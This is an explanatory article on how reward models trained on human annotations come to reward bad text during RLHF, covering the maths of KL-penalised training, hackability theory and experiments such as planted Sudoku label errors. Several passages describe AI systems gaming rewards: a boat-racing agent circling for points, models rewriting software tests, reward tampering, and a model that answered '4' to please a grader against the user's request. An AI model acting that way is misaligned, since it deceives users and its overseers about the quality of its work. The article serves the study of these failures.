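# How reward models trained on human annotations come to reward undesirable text during reinforcement learning

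## How a text generator is trained on a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is used to train a language model when nobody can write down a formula for good text. People judge samples of text, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and an algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its output gets high scores from the reward model. The reward model can be right about nearly all the text in its tests and still give high scores to a particular kind of bad text. Training then makes that kind of text common in the language model's output.

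The procedure applies to conditional text generation, in which a language model writes a text y in response to an input x. In summarisation, x is a document and y is its summary. In translation, x is a sentence in another language, and in dialogue, x is the conversation so far. The language model, called the generator here and the policy in reinforcement-learning papers, produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens.

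The older way to train a generator is imitation, which means raising the probability of texts that people have written. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) described two problems with this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI project that trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Imitation treats an invented fact as no more serious than a harmless choice between synonyms, and it pulls the generator towards bad human examples as well as good ones. Automatic measures of quality were not a good substitute. ROUGE, which counts the overlap of words with a reference summary, matched the labellers' choices about 57% of the time on summaries from imitation-trained models, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the better models that the project later trained. Human judgement was a better target, and as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement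 Learning from Human Feedback*, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

### Collecting the annotations

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. Researchers collect human annotations, fit a reward model to them, and then train the generator on a further set of inputs, using the reward model to score its outputs. Annotators may rate a text on a scale, pick the better of two texts for the same input, or mark the errors in a text. For a set of Chinese-to-English translations, experts marked up to five of the most serious errors in each and graded them major or minor. In the phrase "state-owned enterprises and advantageous private enterprises", for example, the word "advantageous" is a major error.

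The Reddit project collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. Its labellers, hired through a freelancing site and two labelling firms, wrote down what they thought each summary meant before seeing the post. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one summary was better than the other.

On a subset of comparisons that the researchers also judged, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The difference between the two figures is within the margin of error, so labellers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another. At these rates, a second careful reader would have reversed about a quarter of the judgements. Stiennon and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the difficulty and subjectivity of the comparisons.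 When the researchers discussed cases, their agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from points that one reader had missed, although discussion also draws people towards a common answer. Agreement was lower, around 65%, when both summaries came from the same generator after reinforcement learning.

Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers still usually collected only one label per pair, because they preferred more pairs to more accurate labels. When they tried dropping the labels that annotators were unsure about, the reward model got worse.

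### Fitting the reward model

A reward model usually begins as a copy of a language model. Stiennon and colleagues took their imitation-trained summariser and added a layer that turns its internal representation of a post and a summary into a single number, r(x, y). To fit that number to choices between pairs they needed a rule connecting scores with choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two texts A and B written for the same input, it sets

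P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.5 and summary B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is σ(1), or about 73%. If the annotator chooses A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a push nearly three times as strong. If annotators choose the text like A in 73% of the pairs that the model treats as similar to this one, these pushes balance when the gap is 1. The gap in reward therefore reflects how consistently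 people prefer one sort of text to another, not how much better that text is.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score for a given post would not change it. Because a single score therefore has no meaning by itself, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. If the annotations are ratings instead, the network learns to predict the rating. For annotations that mark errors, Pang and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate whether each token lies in an error-free stretch, which gives every token its own reward.

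To check a reward model, its makers set some annotated comparisons aside before training. Held-out accuracy is the share of these in which the model gives the higher score to the text that the annotator preferred. Disagreement among people limits how high this accuracy can usefully go. On summaries of news articles, a kind of text absent from its training data, the larger Reddit reward model (6.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network) agreed with labellers on 66.5% of comparisons. Labellers agreed with each other on 66.9%, so the model's accuracy was about as high as it could usefully go. Doubling the number of comparisons raised held-out accuracy on Reddit summaries by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8.

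The larger model also did well on some harder checks. When labellers made small edits to improve existing summaries, it preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it preferred the correct original 97.2% of the time. These figures are averages over a chosen set of pairs and count only which text in each pair scored higher, so a wrongly ranked pair lowers accuracy by the same amount whether the worse text's score is slightly or greatly inflated.

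### Training the generator

The generator starts as the imitation-trained model, and a frozen copy of that model serves as the reference model. Training needs inputs but no further annotations. For each new post x the generator writes a summary y, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm works to increase

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability the generator now gives to the text, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the deduction. The logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the texts the generator writes, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the generator has moved from its starting point, so the deduction is called the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used it to keep the generator from collapsing into a single way of writing and to keep its output close to the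 kind of text the reward model was trained on.

The penalty is mild even when a text's probability changes greatly. If a text becomes a thousand times likelier than it was under the reference model, its log-ratio is 6.9. With β at 0.05, the project's final setting, that lowers its reward by 0.35 points. The larger of the two final generators ended with a KL divergence of 14, so its typical summary was more than a million times likelier than under the reference model, and the average deduction was 0.7 points. For a summary of forty tokens, this corresponds to an average factor of only about 1.4 per token.

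A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the generator. Suppose the generator writes four summaries of one post and their rewards, including the penalty, are 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. The average is 1.0. The algorithm changes the generator's parameters so that the first summary becomes more probable, the second stays about as probable as before, and the last two become less probable, each in proportion to its distance from the average. The generator then writes new summaries with the updated parameters, and the cycle repeats. The Reddit project ran a million summaries through this cycle. It trained another network to estimate the expected reward instead of averaging several attempts, and it used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a variant that limits how much a single update can change the generator. Pang and colleagues used a simpler algorithm and argued that the choice of algorithm has little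 effect on whether bad text gets high rewards.

The reward model in the Reddit project gave each summary a single score, so a training step that favors a high-scoring summary tends to favor everything in it, including words that contributed nothing to the score. These accidental features cancel out only over many samples. The algorithm can reinforce only what the generator writes. If a phrase appears once in a thousand texts and scores above average, it becomes slightly more frequent, so it appears more often in the next round of samples and is reinforced more often.

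The method works well when the reward model is sound. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter generator to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. Part of the gain came from the summaries being longer. Much heavier optimisation against an earlier reward model made the summaries worse again.

Best-of-n also uses a reward model, but without training the generator. The generator writes n texts for the same input, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the unaided generator is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 for n = 8 and only 5.2 for n = 512. Best-of-n takes a lot of computation, since it discards all but one of the texts each time, but it is easy to study. Stiennon and colleagues took it as far as n = 2,048. Labellers found its summaries about as good as those from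 PPO at the same average reward, even though PPO had moved the generator further from the reference model.

### Three collections of text

The reward model is trained on texts that people annotated, and its held-out accuracy measures how well it performs on more texts of the same kind. If the annotated texts came from a model much like the generator before reinforcement learning, that accuracy is also a fair guide to how well the reward model performs in the first rounds of training. It is a weaker guide to the later rounds, because every update shifts the generator's output toward text that the reward model scores highly.

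The Reddit project did more than most to keep the three together. It repeated its cycle of labelling and training several times, sending summaries from newer generators to the labellers. Even so, according to its published breakdown of the data, about 63% of the comparisons behind the final reward models involved only human-written summaries and the output of imitation-trained models. About 23% included at least one summary from a generator that had been through reinforcement learning, always an earlier generator trained against an earlier reward model. None could have come from the final generators, because those were trained against the final reward models.

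### Where learned rewards remain in use

By 2026, developers had moved much of this training to rewards that don't rely on a learned model. If a task has a checkable answer, a program can compare the solution of a mathematics problem with the known result or run code against its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a learned reward is an approximation with flaws that the generator can exploit. It concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way.

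*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared training with a reward model to training with an automatic checker. The experiments trained copies of one small language model with the same algorithm and number of prompts, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. Training on conversation with a reward model raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, from 4.3% to 61.2%, while training on mathematics with an automatic checker raised it to 29.9%. On a standard mathematics test, the two models scored almost the same, at 79.2% and 79.8%. Another language model judged the open-ended answers, so the win rates reflect its preferences, which may differ from those of careful readers. These runs had no KL penalty (β = 0).

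The other common reward for open-ended work is a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. A language model checks each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into a score. This makes it easier to see why a text received its score, but, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, the reward then depends heavily on the quality of the judge. Developers often combine all of these rewards. The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a language model trained with rule-based checkers for logic and code, a reward model fitted to preference pairs for tasks without checkable answers, and a rubric judge for research reports. Replacing annotators with a language model does not settle what good writing is, either. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that off-the-shelf judges, and rubrics generated by language models, systematically underrated expert human writing relative to fluent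 machine prose, so a generator trained on their scores would learn to write worse.

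## What reward gaming is, and why high test accuracy does not prevent it

Pang and colleagues write that reward gaming commonly means that the proxy reward (the reward model's score) rises during training while the true reward (the quality that careful human judges would find) falls or stays level. They also use the term more broadly, for any training run that converges on high scores while undesirable patterns become common in the generator's text. A single bad summary with a high score is only an error in the reward model, but it becomes reward gaming when training makes such summaries common.

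### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, wanted to know when it is safe to optimise a proxy, and began with an easier question: could any improvement in the proxy make the true result worse? Write J(π) for the average reward that a generator π earns. Two rewards, with averages J₁ and J₂, are hackable over a set of generators if the set contains some π and π′ for which

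J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are hackable on a set of generators if the set contains a pair, π and π′, such that replacing π with π′ raises one reward and lowers the other. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. The definition does not depend on whether any training algorithm would move from π to π′.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, where cleaning each room has a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's choice of rooms is fixed, but becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on nine days in ten, averages 0.9 a day on both rewards. One that cleans only the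 kitchen, every day, gets a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. Switching from the kitchen routine to the attic routine therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

A text generator is a randomised policy, since it draws each token from a probability distribution. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all randomised policies, and over any subset with volume, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. The result still holds when only policies that already do well on the proxy are considered, because that set has volume too.

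A reward model can rank every text correctly and still rank generators incorrectly. Suppose a post has three possible summaries, bad, fair and good, with true values 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model scores them 0, 1.5 and 2. It orders every pair correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. A generator that writes the bad summary 45% of the time and the good one 55% of the time averages 1.1 on both scales. A generator that always writes the fair summary averages 1.5 on the reward model's scale but only 1.0 in true value, so the reward model favors the worse generator. This happens because averages depend on the gaps between scores, while accuracy depends only on their order. There is little reason to expect the gaps to be right, since pairwise choices do not record how much better one text is than the other.

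If the set of policies is finite, there is always a non-constant proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward, provided that the policies do not all lie along a single line in the space of possible behaviour. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition in correcting the theorem. The finite case covers a developer choosing among ten saved versions of a model, but not one running gradient updates.

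The theorem may not apply to a real generator either. A network with billions of parameters can express only a small subset of all possible distributions over text, and the proof doesn't cover subsets with no volume. Skalse and colleagues found that some infinite sets of this kind allow unhackable pairs and some don't. This exception probably helps little, since the three-summary example needs only a generator that can shift probability fairly freely among three texts.

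A learned reward is almost certainly hackable, but that alone is less worrying than the word suggests. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". One misordered pair of policies makes two rewards hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find that pair. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward. For example, an agent rewarded for washing dishes could in principle solve climate change instead. That option makes its reward hackable, though no one expects training on dishwashing to uncover it. Skalse and colleagues suggest two looser definitions for later work. One would ignore reversals in which the true reward changes by less than some threshold, and the other would weight misordered policies by the chance that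 training meets them.

The theorem therefore does not establish how often gaming happens or how bad it gets, which has to be tested by experiment. Skalse and colleagues cite a study that built faulty proxies by hand in nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. Pang and colleagues say their experiments on text, covered in the next sections, show that gaming exists under reasonable settings. They leave the question of how easily it arises to others.

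### Tampering, faulty rules and models that reason about their graders

Pang and colleagues write "reward gaming" instead of the more common "reward hacking" because the more common term also covers reward tampering. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) explains the difference. In gaming, an agent exploits a mistake in what the reward function rewards. In tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward, for example by changing the code, the register that holds the score, or the human feedback. Super Mario World lets a player execute arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score. A more accurate reward model would prevent gaming but not tampering, which has to be prevented with more secure software. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the same distinction.

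Skalse and colleagues think the distinction between reward gaming and reward tampering is somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could detect tampering and penalise it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) mostly drops the distinction, treating padded answers, flattery and rewritten software tests as ways to exploit the same gap between true and proxy reward. This is reasonable for agents that can edit files. But a summariser only submits text to a scoring network, so it has almost nothing to tamper with, and the whole problem lies in the scores the network assigns.

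The best-known example of reward gaming comes from a hand-written scoring rule, not a learned reward. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players. The scoring rule worked as the game's designers wrote it. It didn't depend on annotations that could be wrong, and a programmer who saw the fault could fix it by changing a line.

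Pang and colleagues include a borderline example, the negotiation agents that Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained at Facebook in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). Two agents exchanged messages to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each had its own private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and scored the value of the items it received, or nothing if the two reported different deals. When both agents learned, their messages drifted away from human language. To prevent this, Lewis and colleagues froze one agent as an imitation of human negotiators and gave the other an ordinary imitation update after every four reinforcement updates. The reward was a points rule that ignored language, so it did not penalize incomprehensible messages. Learned rewards can also fail to penalize such messages, but they do so because annotations are missing, and people can supply those.

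The frozen partner was a kind of proxy for human partners. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score against it from 5.4 to 7.1, but the same agent averaged 4.3 against people, slightly below the 4.7 of an agent trained only by imitation. It scored lower because fewer of its negotiations ended in a deal (67% versus 77%).

A model can game its reward without knowing that it has a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies models that do know. It defines reward-seeking as representing the grader and acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one evaluation, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata showed that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give the grader an even number, and answered 4.

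Reward-seeking and gaming can each occur without the other. A model may learn a narrow habit of marking difficult software tests "skip" without considering how it is rewarded, and a reward-seeking model may behave well under a sound grader. Still, the two tend to occur together. Højmark and colleagues trained pairs of copies of a model on documents that made opposite claims about what graders reward, then measured how far the copies' behaviour diverged. In one open model, earlier training in reward hacking had widened that gap from 33 percentage points to 86; in another it made much less difference. The generators in Pang and colleagues' experiments were small translation and summarisation networks, so it is implausible that their gaming came from reasoning about the grader.

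### Cases that strain the definition

Whether a run counts as reward gaming depends on a standard of quality that someone has to state separately from the question the annotators answered. When Pang and colleagues rewarded a summariser for faithfulness alone, it wrote almost nothing but two-word summaries. A two-word summary can be perfectly faithful to the article, so if faithfulness is the true reward, the score is right and this isn't gaming. It is gaming if the true reward is what a reader wants from a summary, because the summariser has found a very easy way to score well without it.

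Labellers preferred the Reddit summaries partly because they were longer, and a longer summary is often better because it leaves less out. Growth in length is therefore a sign of gaming only if the score keeps rising after quality has levelled off. The two definitions differ on an answer padded with harmless filler that leaves its quality unchanged. Pang and colleagues would count this as gaming, because their definition includes cases where the true reward stays level. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, it would not be enough to make two rewards hackable, because the true reward has to fall.

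A single reply that opens with "Great question!" is harmless, and a judge reading one reply at a time has no reason to mark it down. When most replies open this way, the repetition is a defect in the collection as a whole. A reward that scores texts one by one cannot detect it, and neither can a true reward defined the same way. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue more generally in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and one text really were the best, nobody would want a language model to produce only that text.

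Such repetition can arise even when the scores contain no errors. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that, in an idealised model of training, the push on an outcome equals its current probability multiplied by its advantage (its reward minus the average reward). If two openings score equally well and both beat the average, the more common one gets the bigger push, and its lead in probability grows. This is gaming in the broad sense of an undesirable pattern with high rewards, but relabelling single replies would not remove it.

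### How a rare error becomes typical output

It remains to explain how a reward model with excellent test results can lead a generator so far astray. The argument runs as follows.

1. Held-out accuracy is an average over a fixed collection of annotated texts.
2. A reward model can overrate every text that contains some rare pattern at almost no cost to that average.
3. Reinforcement learning shifts the generator's probability towards whatever the reward model scores highly.
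4. So a pattern that was rare in the collection can become typical of the generator's output, with no warning from the accuracy figure.

Accuracy is by definition an average over a fixed collection. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the collection an explicit part of their formula for accuracy, and warn that accuracy measured on a benchmark may be misleading when the current generator's texts differ much from the benchmark's.

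Suppose a pattern appears in one text in a thousand. About 0.2% of randomly drawn pairs then include it, so a reward model that got every one of those pairs wrong would lose 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. That loss would be too small to notice on a test set of 5,000 pairs, where sampling error alone is about 0.6 points either way at around 70% accuracy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) anticipated this danger, noting that a learned reward over a high-dimensional space may be open to hacking if its values are pathologically high along even one dimension. Pang and colleagues later produced a failure in text generation with a reward model that was right on 99.3% of its test set.

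For the shift in probability there is an exact result. For one input x, training tries to maximise the average reward minus the KL penalty:

F(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where both sums run over all possible texts y. Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

F(π) = β Σ π(y|x) log[π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / π(y|x)].

The numerator in the brackets is almost a probability distribution over texts. Its values are positive, but they add up to some number Z(x) instead of 1. Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution,

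π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

and putting that back into the formula for F leaves

F(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the generator. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are the same. The best generator is therefore π*, which is the reference model with each text's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. Korbak and colleagues give the result, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the algebra line by line.

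Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, where the reference model is the prior belief and the exponentiated reward is the evidence. In this interpretation, an inflated score is false evidence that the update counts in full.

Rescaling cancels when one compares two texts a and b:

π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = [π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x)] × exp((r(x, a) − r(x, b))/β).

The exponent is the reward gap divided by a number that is usually well below 1. Suppose a pattern appears in one in a thousand texts sampled from the reference model, and every text with the pattern scores exactly one point more than every text without it.

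| Penalty strength β | Odds of the pattern multiplied by | Share of texts with the pattern at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |

A one-point error is modest, corresponding to a predicted preference of 73 to 27. At β = 0.05, the final setting in the Reddit project, it would put the pattern in more than 99.99% of texts, and an advantage of only 0.35 points, a predicted preference of about 59 to 41, would put it in half. The effect of a given β depends on the spread of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. With no penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or splits it among texts tied for the highest score. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that, for a wider family of penalties, the reward, the reference model and the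 strength of the penalty jointly determine the target distribution, and a weak penalty tends to concentrate it.

Because of the exponential, a pattern can also spread even when its average score looks normal. Suppose that texts with the pattern score no better than others on average, but one in a hundred of them scores a point higher. At β = 0.1, the pattern still grows from 0.1% of texts to about 18%, and nearly all of those texts are the overrated ones.

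Test accuracy counts all of a reward model's errors equally, but the errors that lead to reward gaming are those that score bad text above most of what the generator would otherwise write. If the reward model rates a terrible summary as merely poor, training does not push the generator toward it, because other summaries score higher. If it underrates a good kind of summary, the generator writes fewer of them, which is a loss but does not make a fault spread through its output.

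The same arithmetic explains the method's successes, since a pattern that deserves its extra point grows just as fast. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) also treats preference training as exponential tilting. It finds that the training improves welfare when the objective is stable and aligned with what users want, but can amplify the mistake when the learned reward is misaligned with true quality.

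### Training that stops early, and patterns that never turn up

No real generator reaches π*. Practical algorithms, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, optimise substitutes that only approximate this objective, and developers stop them after a limited number of steps. The table therefore shows the direction in which training pushes a generator, but it cannot be used to predict where a given run will end.

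But a rare pattern can take over even if a run stays far from the optimum. Moving a pattern from one text in a thousand to every text, and changing nothing else, takes a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9. The larger of the final Reddit generators ended at 14, which was more than enough for such a shift, though it evidently changed in better ways instead. Best-of-n sampling can also make a rare pattern common, without any training. If texts with the pattern always outscore the rest, the chosen text has the pattern whenever at least one of the n samples does. For a one-in-a-thousand pattern, that happens 0.8% of the time with n = 8, 40% with n = 512, and 87% with n = 2,048.

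Training speed also depends on the reward model, though not on its accuracy. Razin and colleagues proved that training is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to the texts the generator is likely to write, so training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower than training with a much less accurate one. Developers therefore have reason to want widely spread scores, but at the same β, a wider spread also increases the exponent for any pattern the reward model overrates.

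A more serious objection is that training can reinforce a pattern only after the generator writes it. The formula for π* covers every text with nonzero probability, but a training run uses only the texts the generator samples. A one-in-a-thousand pattern would have appeared about a thousand times in the Reddit project's run of a million summaries, even if its frequency had never changed, while a one-in-a-billion pattern would very probably not have appeared. Training is therefore unlikely to reinforce most of the strange strings of characters that happen to break a reward model, at least at the start.

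In Sinha and colleagues' equation, the push on a pattern is proportional to its current probability, so a rare pattern that does turn up spreads very slowly at first. Suppose the one-in-a-thousand pattern has its one-point advantage, all other text is treated as a single alternative, and there is no KL penalty. The rise from 0.1% to 1% then takes 89% of the time the pattern needs to reach half of all texts. The rise from 1% to 10% takes another 9%, and the rest takes very little time. Halfway through this period, the pattern is still in only about 0.2% of texts, so a developer who read a few hundred samples might well see no examples of it. Real networks do not follow this schedule exactly. They share parameters across inputs, so reinforcing a phrase after one post can make it likelier after many others, which would shorten the slow beginning.

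The need to sample a pattern before training can reinforce it also gives limited protection, because some of the worst patterns are not rare to begin with. Pang and colleagues point out that degenerate outputs, such as unreasonably short translations and repetitive text, often have high probability under generators trained only by imitation. Other patterns could develop gradually. A generator that seldom repeats a phrase ten times may often repeat it twice, and if that scores well, repeating it three times becomes more likely.

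### Three ways for bad text to earn a high score

None of this explains why the score is inflated. Pang and colleagues trace such scores to three sources, each of which can be identified by asking a question about the annotated data.

If annotators carelessly mark every long paragraph as effective negotiation, the reward model learns to score long paragraphs as effective. The error is in the labels, which the model has learned correctly.

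A reward model can learn to reward an irrelevant feature even when every rating is accurate. For example, every translation containing "united nations" in the training data might happen to be a good one, perhaps because of where the researchers found their sentences. The reward model then learns to give the phrase itself a high score. Pang and colleagues call this a naturally occurring spurious correlation.

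If the annotated data contain no gibberish, they don't determine what score gibberish should get. The reward model will still give it a score, which may be high. This is called covariate shift, because the generator has come to write kinds of text that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data.

The questions matter because each cause needs a different repair. Wrong labels need correcting, coincidental correlations need counterexamples, and unfamiliar text needs annotating. The causes overlap somewhat. A coincidental correlation between mentioning the United Nations and good ratings survives only because the data lack bad translations that mention it, which is also a gap in coverage. It differs from covariate shift because the feature appeared in the reward model's training data with good ratings.

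Covariate shift explains the two-word summary less well. Pang and colleagues classify it that way because their annotated data contained no summary that short. But annotators asked only whether a summary is faithful might approve a two-word one every time. In that case, more labels would not fix the problem, and the researchers would have to ask annotators a different question.

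## Wrong labels: careless errors and persuaded annotators

How much harm wrong labels do depends less on how many there are than on whether they err in the same direction. Suppose careful readers would choose text A over text B 90% of the time, and lapses of attention reverse one label in five, whatever the texts. The annotations then favour A in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases. More generally, if readers prefer A with probability p and random slips flip a fraction ε of the labels, the share q of labels that favour A satisfies

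q − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2).

As long as careless errors flip fewer than half of the labels, the better text still gets the higher reward in expectation, but by a smaller margin. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if errors reduce a 90% preference to 74%, the reward gap falls from about 2.2 to about 1.05. Training still pushes the generator toward the better text, but less strongly.

Now suppose annotators judge 10,000 comparisons correctly except for the 50 on one rare topic, where they choose the worse text every time. The error rate is 0.5% instead of 20%, but a reward model that fits the data well will score the worse text higher on that topic. Random flips at a rate of 20% would almost never cause this, because the chance that they reverse at least half of those 50 labels is about two in a million.

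Experiments with random noise mostly support this. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human choices between chatbot replies, after swapping some of the labels at random. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The average reward gap halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for a network with 86 million parameters, and about 33% for one with 2 billion. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar tolerance on a standard test of reward models, where accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the training labels random and 75.7% with half random.

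Random noise can still do harm. When Wu swapped half of the labels, which leaves no information in them, the reward model's scores still tended to rise with reply length. In best-of-n selection with this model, the scores of the chosen replies kept rising with n, but a reward model trained on the original labels scored those replies no higher than random ones. Swapping 30% of the labels did far more damage when the swaps fell on the closest pairs than when they fell on the clearest ones. Real mistakes probably cluster on close pairs, because people find those hard to judge.

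Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise at 3.6% in one human-labelled dataset and at 39% in HH-RLHF. If 39% of HH-RLHF's labels had been flipped at random throughout the data, no model could agree with more than about 61% of held-out labels. But *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that a large reward model agrees with about 72% on the helpfulness part of the dataset. So either the 39% estimate includes legitimate differences of opinion, or many of the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn.

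Annotators who work under the same conditions may well make the same errors. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that prolonged stress or distressing material could shift what a whole workforce rewards, but they have not measured this. They also point out that averaging removes independent errors centred on the right answer but leaves a shift that most annotators share, which is true whatever causes the shift.

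### Five hundred mislabelled grids

Pang and colleagues turned Sudoku into a text-generation task to see what a small, consistent error does during training. A valid Sudoku grid has 81 cells filled with the numbers 1 to 9, with no repeats in any row, column or 3-by-3 box. They wrote each grid row by row as a sequence of 81 numbers. The generator receives the first 36 to 80 numbers of a valid grid and has to write the rest.

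The researchers chose the task because the right output depends on the input, as in translation or summarisation, but a few lines of code can check whether an output is correct and so give the exact true reward. They could also plant a misleading feature in the data and control how often it appeared, which they found difficult with real text.

The reward model was a very small classifier, and the reward was its estimate of the probability that a grid is valid. Its data consisted of 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. Of the grids labelled valid, 500 were invalid, so 0.05% of all labels were wrong. Those 500 grids were the only ones in the data that ended in 7. Pang and colleagues meant this to imitate annotators who mislabel every sentence on some rare topic.

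The classifier was right on 99.3% of its test set, but it classified all 1,000 of another set of invalid grids ending in 7 as valid. The test could not have exposed this error. Few such grids were in the test set, and those few carried the same wrong label because they came from the same data, so the classifier's wrong answers on them were counted as correct.

A generator trained only to imitate the 500,000 grids labelled valid completed 74.7% of its grids correctly. The 500 bad examples did little harm because they made up only a thousandth of its training data. Under reinforcement learning against the classifier, fewer than 15% of the grids were valid at any point in training, even though the average reward rose above 0.8, which should mean that more than 80% were valid. About 85% of the grids ended in 7, compared with only 0.1% of the correct completions of the same inputs.

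This is close to the one-in-a-thousand pattern in the earlier arithmetic, and works the same way. A generator trained to imitate the data will occasionally write a final 7, and the classifier scores that grid highly whatever the other cells contain. For many inputs a final 7 breaks the rules, so the generator gets the high score with an invalid grid. Once the 7 is in place, filling in the remaining cells correctly adds little reward.

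The result depends on the researchers having left out correctly labelled invalid grids that end in 7, so the classifier never saw a grid ending in 7 with the label "invalid". In an ordinary collection, about one in nine grids would end in 7. Had the researchers kept these, roughly 55,000 correctly labelled invalid grids would have ended in 7, far outnumbering the 500 wrong labels. The researchers also chose the KL penalty strength that gave the highest reward on validation data. A developer who can measure only the proxy would naturally do the same, but this choice favours gaming the proxy.

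Because the true reward is exact and the planted error is known, the experiment shows that a very small labelling error can ruin a generator. It does not estimate how often real annotators make an error that is perfectly consistent and tied to such a simple feature. The networks were also tiny, and anyone who checked a few grids would have noticed the problem immediately.

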